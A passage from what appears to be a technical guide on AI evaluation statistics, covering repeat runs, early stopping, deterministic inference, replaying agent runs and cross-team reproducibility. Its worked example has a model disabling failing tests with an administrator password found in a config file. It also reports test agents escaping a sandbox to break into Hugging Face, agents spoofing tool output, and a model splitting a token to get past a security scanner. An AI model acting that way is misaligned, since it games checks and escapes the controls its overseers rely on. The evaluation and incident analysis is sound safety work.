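When the brackets are multiplied out, one term grows with K (σ_b² × K × c_g) and another shrinks with it (σ_w² × c_p/K). Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

K = √[(σ_w² × c_p) / (σ_b² × c_g)].

If a new task costs as much as 40 trials, the best number of runs for the developer is √(0.098 × 40 / 0.15), or about five. Assuming the average stayed at 46%, the table below lists the combinations that would bring the upper end of the interval for tasks of this kind below 50%, with total cost measured in trials.

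| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Trials | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 596 | 596 | 24,436 |
| 2 | 478 | 956 | 20,076 |
| 3 | 439 | 1,317 | 18,877 |
| 5 | 408 | 2,040 | 18,360 |
| 10 | 384 | 3,840 | 19,200 |

Three, five and ten runs cost nearly the same, so the developer doesn't need precise values for the variances or the costs. Zhou and colleagues also found that the number of runs made little difference. In their data, using five runs widened the interval by only 1.3% when the best number was about 16, and by 9% when the best number was between one and two.

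The cost of a trial varies a lot. A trial of a short question may cost a fraction of a cent, so the main expense is writing the question. For an agent that works for hours, a trial may cost nearly as much as creating the task did, and the best number of runs under the formula is then one or two. Two are still better if the developer can afford them, because it can't estimate the within-item variance from a single run.

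### Stopping early

The developer's rule requires all four extra runs unless the developer sets out a statistical method for stopping early. A fixed number of runs is easy to check afterwards, but it can waste trials once the answer is clear. Sequential methods, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s, let an evaluator look at the results as they come in and decide whether to continue.

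Stopping because the result is welcome biases the result. Suppose the model's true rate on the 100 tasks is exactly 50%, and the developer plans up to five runs but stops as soon as the average so far is below 50%. It will get an average below 50% about seven times in ten, compared with a little under half the time if it always completes all five. The reported average will also be about one point too low. Unlike testing into compliance, this doesn't involve ignoring any runs. The bias arises because the developer runs the test again only if the average is still 50% or higher, which gives the average another chance to fall.

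Repeating the test until the result is statistically significant raises the chance of a wrong verdict. If the developer calculates a 95% interval for these tasks after each run and stops when the interval excludes 50%, the chance of a wrong verdict in either direction is 5% after one run but about 14% over five. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer could use an interval of about 98.4% after each run instead. If the average stayed at 46%, it could then stop after the fourth run, saving one run out of five.

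Stopping when the interval is narrow enough causes much less bias. Near the middle of the scale, the interval's width hardly depends on which side of the limit the reading is on. Readings of 46% and 54%, for instance, have the same p(1 − p), so a rule based on width would treat them alike. This is less true near zero, where a run of failures both lowers the estimate and narrows the interval, so the test may stop before a rare success appears.

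*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) also gives a Bayesian argument for early stopping. In Bayesian statistics, conclusions depend on the data and on prior assumptions, but not on why data collection stopped. This is a good reason to trust the estimate if the prior is reasonable. But a regulator may also want to know how often a procedure would pass a model that is over the limit, and the stopping rule affects that. A developer with an interest in the verdict should therefore stop when the interval is narrow enough, or use the stricter intervals, even if its analysis is Bayesian.

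### optstop

In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that stops evaluations automatically. It tracks a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, both for each item and for the model's average on a whole group of items. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it stops testing an item or a group under either of two rules:

- Precision: the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose in advance. In the main tests, this was 5 percentage points from end to end, with a 97% interval.
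- Stabilisation: the interval has almost stopped getting narrower, so more trials would add little.

If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool uses stricter stopping rules. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be five times as narrow, and it makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict. Pilditch checked this on simulated data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. The test stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the stricter rules, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with them.

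That check applied extra caution to estimates below 10%, instead of the default 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above 1%, so it isn't clear that the default setting would have prevented the early stop. An evaluator looking for rare but dangerous behaviour would be safer raising the threshold or switching off early stopping for those tests.

The main experiment covered nine settings, combining three types of score (pass-or-fail, rubric and continuous) with three levels of performance (low, middle and high). Nearly all the settings had 200 items, with ten trials planned for each item. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped, which AISI calls shadow mode. Stopping at those points would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points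 at most.

The percentages depend heavily on how many trials were originally planned. If Pilditch had planned 20 trials per item instead of ten, the savings would have looked even larger. In a smaller experiment with 100 items and five runs, optstop saved 52% on one pass-or-fail test and 46% on another. The models scored above 90% on both tests, and at scores that high, results vary little and intervals narrow quickly.

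The developer would probably save less. At a reading of 46% with a within-item variance of 0.098, a 97% interval 5 points wide for these tasks would take roughly 740 trials, and the plan has only 500. So any saving would have to come from the stabilisation rule or from stopping early on individual tasks.

In another simulation, optstop's 94% intervals for pass-or-fail scores contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the method estimates the average. The variance formulas suggest a more specific cause. The tool calculates its interval for the average success rate on the sampled items, but the simulation's true rate was for the whole population of items. With the simulation's settings, σ_b² and σ_w²/K were equal, so an interval that left out σ_b² would be too narrow by a factor of √2. A 94% interval would then contain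 the population rate about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

If this explanation is right, optstop can help determine how well the model does on the developer's 100 tasks, but its interval shouldn't be used for tasks in general. Even for the developer's tasks, the model has to attempt all 100, and optstop can stop before then. In one of the nine settings, it stopped after trying only 54 of the 200 items.

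The trial also used public benchmarks and fairly old models, such as GPT-4o, and it included no long agent tasks, where savings would matter most. An evaluator can try optstop in shadow mode first, without risk to the result, and should put the items in random order so that an easy opening section doesn't end the test too soon.

### What has to stay the same

Averaging five runs makes sense only if they are runs of the same test. The developer should keep the tools, temperature, and time and token limits the same as in the first run, along with the model version, harness, prompts and grader listed in its rule. It should also make sure that no cache returns answers from an earlier run, because five runs would then contain only the information of one, and the within-item variance would appear to be zero.

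The token limit needs particular care because someone can raise it with good intentions. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed token budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair fails the task, even if it would have finished with a larger budget.

The effect of a limit can be much larger than the noise between runs. In Pilditch's trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for the texts it wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by about 34 points when the maximum length went from 50 to 500 tokens, and by another 27 points when it went from 500 to 5,000. This is an extreme case, since 50 tokens is too few for a good report, and the trial limited how much the model could write rather than how long an agent could work. It still shows that scores obtained under different limits may not be comparable.

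If the developer's model scores 46% with one million tokens per task and 58% with five million, the developer should report both scores, because the average of 52% doesn't describe the model's performance at either budget. The developer should also say which budget the limit refers to. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the larger budget may well be the relevant one, because an attacker can pay for more tokens too. In that case, the developer needs a new set of runs at the larger budget on all the tasks, not just the ones the model failed.

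A developer can also check for changes it doesn't know about, such as an update to the model by its provider. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that uses only the items whose results differ between two runs. If nothing has changed, those items are as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

In the earlier example, ten tasks went from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass, so there is no sign of a change. Suppose instead that 16 went from pass to fail and only four the other way, lowering the reading from 46% to 34%. If each of the 20 tasks was equally likely to switch in either direction, the chance of 16 or more going from pass to fail would be about 0.6%, so the developer should look for a cause before averaging the two runs. If the developer had compared only the totals, as if the runs had used different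 tasks, the 95% interval for the 12-point drop would have been plus or minus 13.5 points, and it could have dismissed the change as noise.

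## Replaying a recorded run

Running the test again gives a better estimate of how often the model succeeds, but it may not settle a dispute about a single trial. Suppose the model's repair to the login page fails the tests several times. According to the transcript, the model then logs in with an administrator's password it found in a configuration file and switches the tests off. The developer's safety team is alarmed, the engineers suspect a fault in the harness, and a manager thinks it was a fluke. Another four runs might not put the model in the same position again.

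The developer can replay the recorded trial instead, but people use the word "replay" for different procedures. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for storing evidence of agent runs, notes that it can mean giving recorded inputs to a live model or reconstructing a run from stored responses. For a disputed trial, it helps to separate three procedures by which parts of the system run again:

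| Procedure | What runs again | What comes from the record | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-execution | Model, harness and tools | Inputs and settings | Is the record true? |
| Replay with recorded replies | Harness or environment, without the model | The model's outputs and, when checking the harness, the tools' replies | Did the harness and environment behave as logged? |
| Continuation | Everything after a chosen step | Everything up to that step | How likely was the disputed act at that point? |

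Mixing these up can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. If the engineers replay the trial with recorded replies and the model appears to use the password again, they have learned nothing about the model, because it never ran.

### Why exact re-execution often fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and at temperature zero it picks the one with the highest score. Its answers can still vary between runs, although this rule should make them repeatable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one Qwen model the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

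The differences start with rounding. Each score is the result of many additions, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each one, so the order of the additions can change the score. Suppose the computer kept three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

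Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the changing order to the way servers process requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size makes the software split the sums differently. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. A re-execution on a quiet night could therefore differ from the original on a busy afternoon, even though nobody changed a setting. Another common explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and its parts finish in a different order on different occasions. The lab argues that this is mostly wrong, because the usual calculation contains no step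 where the finishing order matters.

Hardware and software versions also affect the order. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, and the other requests in the batch can affect which parts.

Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the answer can change too. For an agent, one changed word in a command can also change what the environment returns.

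Even a small rate of token mismatches prevents most long re-executions from reproducing the original output. When Karvonen and colleagues compared recorded tokens with a trusted copy's choices, more than 98% matched. Even if 99% matched and the mismatches were independent, a 500-token answer would match exactly less than 1% of the time.

At temperatures above zero, saving the seed fixes the random numbers used to choose tokens, but not the rounding. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) also warns that a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will return exactly the same output.

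If the developer re-executes the login-page trial and gets the same transcript, that is strong evidence that the record is true, but the developer learns very little from getting a different one.

### Making inference repeatable

Developers can remove the batch effect with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel gives a token the same result whatever else is in the batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), systems with these kernels have produced outputs identical down to the last bit.

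Deterministic output can greatly reduce a server's throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling ten ordinary requests at a total of 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931, because larger batches are more efficient. But if the eleventh request needed deterministic output, all eleven had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that later systems such as SGLang, a program for serving models, have reduced the overhead but are still noticeably slower in deterministic mode.

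*CoRun* (2026) describes a way to keep most of the faster kernels. Most of these kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. CoRun therefore pads every batch to a fixed size while the model generates text, so the shape never changes. It uses deterministic alternatives for the few operations that still depend on a token's position. The padding presumably wastes some computing power when few requests are waiting.

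A company with millions of users may not accept running at half speed, but it could be reasonable for a test of 100 tasks. The developer has to switch deterministic mode on before the original run. Switching it on later gives a repeatable answer, but it may not be the answer the model gave the first time. Karvonen and colleagues note that even with batch-invariant kernels, the model, software and device all have to stay the same.

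Deterministic mode also doesn't make a measurement more precise because, as with cached answers, five runs with the same seed would give no more information than one.

### Checking that the stated model wrote the text

If a re-execution fails, the developer can still check the recorded text without having the model generate it again. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the whole recorded output. At each position, the copy calculates which token it would have chosen after the recorded text up to that point. A mismatch therefore doesn't affect later comparisons, whereas in a re-execution it would. The copy can also process all positions at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text.

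At temperatures above zero, most inference software chooses a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which the seed determines. With the same seed, the checker can calculate the same totals, apart from rounding. It then measures how far the recorded token falls behind the one it would have chosen:

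δ = z(checker's token) − z(recorded token)

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If they were almost tied, δ is small, and rounding is a plausible explanation. A large δ means the model should hardly ever have chosen the recorded token at that point. The checker caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a tolerance. It sets the tolerance by applying the same procedure to text known to come from the right model, on every type of hardware it accepts.

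The team tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each configuration. They deliberately introduced faults and scored how well the method separated faulty from honest output when false alarms were limited to 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, which takes fewer resources to run but is less accurate, the score was above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler fault, compressing only the model's working memory of the text to 8 bits, usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

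A 1% false-alarm rate is still high if the developer checks many transcripts. If it individually checks 500 honest transcripts from five runs, it should expect about five false alarms.

The method worked less well when the tolerance had to cover several types of hardware. For the largest model, it couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It also missed a bug that made the software choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Both were detectable when the checker used the same hardware and software as the original run, and other ways of combining the scores also helped.

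Setting the tolerance also takes some judgment. On the largest model, legitimate differences from one popular implementation were about as large as those from the 8-bit fault, so the team left that implementation out of its main analysis. Someone else might have accepted those differences and set a wider tolerance, which would have hidden the fault.

Without the seed, a checker can measure how improbable the recorded tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needs roughly five to ten times as much text as the check with the seed to detect some faults, such as compression. It is also easy to fool. When they adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the genuine model's, the method did little better than chance, while the check with the seed still worked.

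A more sensitive version compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to a score. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but the provider has to save a compact fingerprint of the activations during the original run. It also tests only whether the right model processed the text, since someone could write a text by hand and pass it through that model to get valid fingerprints.

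For the developer, these checks are most useful for finding the degraded service, which is hard to spot by reading transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. The checks are less suited to the dispute over the password. If someone had altered one sentence of a long transcript, the average over thousands of tokens would barely change, so the checker should examine the disputed passage separately. The checks also don't verify the tools' replies, so the model's own tokens can still match perfectly when a reply in the transcript is false.

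### Replaying an agent with agrepl

Record and replay is an old technique for debugging software. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a recorder logs every input that might vary and the replay feeds them back at the same points. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) applies this to agents with a free tool called agrepl.

The user starts the agent through agrepl, which places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy saves every request to a language model or outside service in a trace, along with the reply. During a replay, the agent's program runs again without network access, and agrepl answers each request with the stored reply to the matching request in the trace. A comparison tool then separates meaningful differences from noise in the web request headers.

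To match requests, agrepl calculates a key for each one. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a different system that also uses keys. Its key for a model call is a hash of the entire request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any character of the input changes. For a tool call, the key is the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

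This kind of key matches only identical requests, so a harness that puts the current time into its prompt will produce a new key on every replay and find no stored reply. Looser matching would avoid the problem but could return the reply to a slightly different request. An agent may also send the same request twice and get different replies, for example when it checks whether a server has started, so the recorder also has to keep the order of the replies.

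Mudasiru replayed five workloads a total of 250 times. Every replay reproduced the recorded run, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%, as expected when there is no wait for a model to answer. This shows that the lookup works on those five workloads, but it is weaker evidence about others. If 30% of all workloads broke the tool, five chosen at random would still all work about 17% of the time. Mudasiru also tested his own tool. A trial by other people on long agent tasks would be more informative.

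Perfect fidelity has a narrow meaning here. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes replay fidelity as internal consistency under the recorded conditions and does not claim that the outside world is unchanged. *The Log is the Agent* calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible, but that holds only because the model's replies come from storage. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) promises "identical results" from a similar feature in the company's tool for building agents, though a live model might still answer differently.

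In the password dispute, the engineers can use such a replay to go through the harness step by step. Suppose they find that it cut off the end of the instructions, including a line that told the model not to use other people's accounts. They can repair the harness, but it will then send a longer prompt, and the trace has no reply to that prompt. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) sensibly counts a replay as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the changed decision depends on. The engineers have to call the model again to find out what it would have done with the full instructions.

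The developer needs to check the environment separately, and can do this by sending the recorded commands to a fresh copy and comparing its replies with the logged ones. If the administrator's password worked in the log but the fresh copy rejects it, either the log or the copy is wrong.

### What to save during the run

*Proof of Execution* divides what a run depends on into things that always give the same result, things one can capture in a snapshot, and varying things that nobody captured. Nothing can be done about the last group afterwards, so the developer should decide what to save before the test starts. For each trial, that means:

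- **Model version.** A name such as "latest" can point to different weights next month. The developer should record the exact version, the inference software and the type of hardware, and keep the weights if it has them.
- **Seed and sampling settings.** *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends recording both the settings the tester requested and those the harness actually sent to the provider, since these can differ.
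- **Prompts.** These include the system prompt, the definitions of the tools and every message, exactly as the model received them.
- **Tool replies.** The recorder should store them in full and in order, with any error messages.
- **Clock.** Each step needs its own timestamp, and the replay should give programs the recorded time when they ask for it.
- **Container image.** A container is a packaged copy of the software environment. The starting image is enough to replay from the beginning, but continuing from a later step also requires the files and running programs as they were at that step.
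- **Code commit.** This identifies the exact version of the harness and grader, including the rules for reading the model's answers and for stopping a trial.

A proxy such as agrepl's captures network traffic, so it won't record what a program reads from a local file or the computer's clock. The easiest way to test the whole archive is to replay one trial on the day of the run, while anything missing from it still exists.

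### Continuing from a recorded step

Even if the record is genuine and the harness worked, the developer still has to address the manager's suggestion that the act was a fluke. The developer restores the environment to the moment just after the model read the password, gives the model the recorded transcript up to that point, and lets it continue. It does this 40 times with different seeds and the original temperature. In six of the continuations, the model uses the password to switch off the tests again.

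The estimated rate is 6/40, or 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 7% to 29%. So the original act probably wasn't a one-in-a-thousand accident. It doesn't count towards the 40, because the developer chose this step only after seeing it happen. Including it would make the rate 7/41, or 17%.

Tools have to work live during a continuation, because the model may make a call that it didn't make in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* notes that a canned list of replies isn't enough in that case, and that the tester should reset the environment between attempts if the tools can change it. Otherwise the second continuation might start with the tests already switched off by the first.

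The 15% is the rate from that step, not from the start of the task. By then the repair had failed several times and the model had seen the password, and most trials may never get that far. If one trial in 20 reaches a similar point, the rate from the start by this route is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%. The model might also reach the same act by another route, which would add to the total. At a rate of 0.75%, the developer would need about 400 complete trials for a 95% chance of seeing the act at least once, so running 40 continuations is an efficient way to study it. But the one-in-20 figure can only come from complete trials.

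The developer can also continue from several different steps to see where the act becomes likely. The results might look like this:

| Starting point | Continuations with the act | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| After the third failed repair | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| After reading the password | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| After writing that it could use the password | 31 of 40 | 78% | 62% to 88% |

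The model could look harmless if only the first row were reported and very dangerous if only the last were, so the starting point should be reported with the rate. The developer should also choose the starting point before seeing any continuations, for the same reason that it should fix the number of re-tests in advance.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related procedure for testing safeguards. The company had paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods because the model had got around restrictions on its environment. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the environments where this had happened, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access soon afterwards.

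OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model might not take the same action in every replay, because of randomness and because the reconstructed environments were imperfect. This makes a replay in which the act doesn't recur harder to interpret, since the safeguard may have worked or the model may simply have done something else. OpenAI gave no counts, and small counts can mislead. If the act fell from six of 40 continuations to one of 40 after the developer added a safeguard, a difference at least that large would still occur about 11% of the time with a safeguard that did nothing.

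### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when the agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed reports that followed in August relied mainly on stored transcripts, and their findings about what happened don't come from replaying the incident.

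METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other on an improvised message board. The investigators couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident.

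METR could still count what the agents had done. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. But the agents were reading each other's messages, so these were not 533 independent trials. With access to the model, investigators could have resumed a run from the point where an agent first read about the attack, with and without a particular message, to see how much that message mattered.

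The records also had gaps that can make replay difficult. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the action times and check its method against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had been reset.

At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had tampered with, mostly as small experiments. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the log showed the output "SPOOFTEST". Checking the model's tokens would probably have revealed nothing wrong, because the model did write the command. Rerunning the command in a clean environment would have shown that the output was false.

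OpenAI's technical report describes running its automatic review system over recorded trials from the incident. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trial. This is closer to re-grading than to replay, because the agents' actions stay fixed. It can show what the system would have flagged, but not what the agents would have done after being blocked. An agent may work around a block. In OpenAI's July account of its long-running model, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. To find out whether the agents in the incident would have given up, OpenAI would have had to continue the trials from the moment of the block.

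OpenAI also built a new evaluation after the incident to measure how often models compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. Using the instructions and harness from its coding product could reduce the rate to less than 1% of that under the simpler research setup. The comparison uses new trials, so it provides some evidence of how well the product's safeguards work but doesn't establish why the original agents acted as they did. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that outside investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

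### Other tasks and retired models

Forty continuations of the login-page trial give a fairly good estimate of how often the model misuses a password from that step, but not of how often it would do so across all 100 tasks or in real use. Continuing from a disputed step in each of several tasks wouldn't solve this, because the developer would be choosing places where something had already gone wrong. To estimate the rate across tasks, the developer needs to run complete trials on a fair sample of them.

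Continuations should not count toward the 46% result. A failed trial remains a failure even if the model solves the task in half of the continuations from step 30. Replacing the trial with a successful continuation would be another way of testing until the model passes.

A recorded run can't be continued with its original model once that model has been retired. The developer could give the transcript to the model's successor, but the result would show how the successor behaves in a situation that another model created. Engineers can still use the stored replies to check the harness, and they can rerun the commands if they have the container image.

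A developer can usually avoid this problem with its own models by keeping the weights and inference software until the time for disputing a result has passed. A security incident may justify locking a model away, but encrypted weights can be restored under supervision if someone keeps the key. An outside tester that reaches the model through a provider can't control how long it stays available, so the tester should get the retirement date in writing before the test begins and run any continuations before that date.

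## Measurement by someone else

The developer's five runs average 46% on its 100 tasks. The developer then gives the tasks to an outside team, which runs the model on them once in its own harness and gets 55%. The two results fall on either side of the 50% limit, so the developer has to find out whether they differ only by chance.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats a test with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the team or the set-up changes. The developer's five runs tested only repeatability. If the developer's harness cuts off long answers, for instance, it did so in all five runs, and the results could still be close together.

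### Whether two readings conflict

To compare two readings, A and B, an evaluator can divide the gap between them by their combined uncertainty:

|A − B| / √(h_A² + h_B²)

Here h_A and h_B are the half-widths of the two 95% intervals. If the true rates are equal, the ratio exceeds 1 only about 5% of the time, so a value above 1 counts as a conflict. Calibration laboratories use nearly the same ratio, called the Eₙ number, to compare their results.

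The verdict on the developer's 9-point gap depends on which intervals go into the formula:

| Intervals for | Developer, five runs | Outside team, one run | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of this kind | 8.1 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| These 100 tasks | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.3 |

The narrower intervals are the right ones here because both teams used the same tasks. The wider intervals suggest no problem, but they allow for luck in which tasks the developer happened to write, and unusually easy tasks would be easy for both teams. With the narrower intervals, a value of 1.3 means that the set-ups probably differ in some way that affects the score.

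People often check whether the two intervals overlap instead, which misses some conflicts. If the outside team had got 54%, its interval for these tasks would have overlapped the developer's, but the value would still have been 1.2.

A value below 1 doesn't prove that the set-ups agree. If they truly differed by 5 points, comparing five runs from one team with one run from the other would reveal a conflict only about 31% of the time. With five runs from each team, the chance would be about 71%.

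### One change at a time

The outside team used different people and a different harness, so the gap could come from either. A re-measurement is easier to interpret if it goes in steps:

| Step | If the readings agree | If they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks and harness, another team | The result doesn't depend on who runs the test | One team did something that the written procedure leaves out, or a provider served the model differently |
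| Same tasks, another harness | The result doesn't depend much on the harness | The reading describes the model together with its harness |
| New tasks held in reserve | The result extends to similar tasks | Someone tuned the model or harness to the old tasks, or the new tasks differ in difficulty |

When two teams share tasks and a harness, they also share any broken tasks, wrong answer keys and loopholes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Part of this problem remains when they share only the questions. In a newsletter on the difficulties of benchmarking, Epoch AI says that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, match those from its own runs. This is good evidence that developers report these scores accurately, but it doesn't show whether a model had seen the questions in training, because such a model would do well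 in both teams' runs.

An outside team's score can also match the developer's because of how the team looks for bugs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a badly served model. But if the team looks for bugs only while its score is far from 46%, its agreement is no longer independent. It would be better for the team to settle its set-up and finish its runs before it learns the developer's score.

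The developer should write the reserve tasks together with the others, assign tasks to the two sets at random, and keep the reserve set away from anyone who trains the model or adjusts the harness. The wider intervals apply to these new tasks, so if the outside team runs 100 of them once, even a gap of 12 points from the developer's average could be chance. A larger gap could mean that the original tasks leaked, or only that the reserve tasks are harder. To check, the outside team can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote the tasks. If its score drops by a similar amount on the reserve tasks, a leak is an unlikely explanation.

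### How far the set-up moves a score

Even a simple test like GPQA-Diamond has several versions. Popular software libraries use different prompts and set the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported this 6-point range as an effect of the configuration. Epoch said the differences weren't statistically significant with only 198 questions. The simple formula for the intervals gives a conflict value of about 0.7. Those intervals are too wide for runs on the same questions, but Epoch also saw scores vary about this much when it repeated a single implementation. The range is therefore poor evidence that the prompt or temperature mattered.

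The harness has a much clearer effect on agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems, Epoch found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If each score came from one run and was near 65%, the conflict values would be about 1.9 and 2.5, even with the wider intervals. A harness sets the prompts, tools and sampling settings together, so a score gap between two harnesses doesn't show which of these caused it.

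The choice of provider can matter even more with open models, because many companies serve the same model. Epoch tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder.

Much of that gap probably came from failed requests. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut answers short. Epoch retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Epoch normally fixes nearly all such errors before publishing a score, so a careful evaluator would probably see smaller differences.

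Other faults produce no error message. Epoch sent some requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to providers, and one provider didn't receive the correct setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. This is a problem for outside testers, because people most want test results when a model has just come out.

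A model can also score lower if the tester calls it through the wrong interface. MiniMax, an AI developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-Bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one. The company has an interest in recommending its own interface.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness is no less important with newer models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

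The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a feature called compaction. The two scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare them row by row:

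| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal reasoning effort, the gap is about 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at "high". More reasoning generally helped in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the other, so testing its effect in only one harness would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

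ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface.

OpenAI had already argued for the other approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both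 settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so it argues that the higher score better matches real use.

OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is a good one for measuring what a model can do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer. A safety committee that saw only the 62.7% would underestimate what customers can get from Astra. The Standard harness is still better for ranking models from different companies, since a harness customised for each model makes it hard to tell whether the model or the customisation produced the score.

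The Network similarly says that evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but may vary prompts and settings between models when the aim is to find out what each can do.

The worst option is to compare scores from different harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it did too. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to publish labeled results from both harnesses.

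### Looking for the cause of a gap

The developer and the outside team can start with the checks that need no new model calls:

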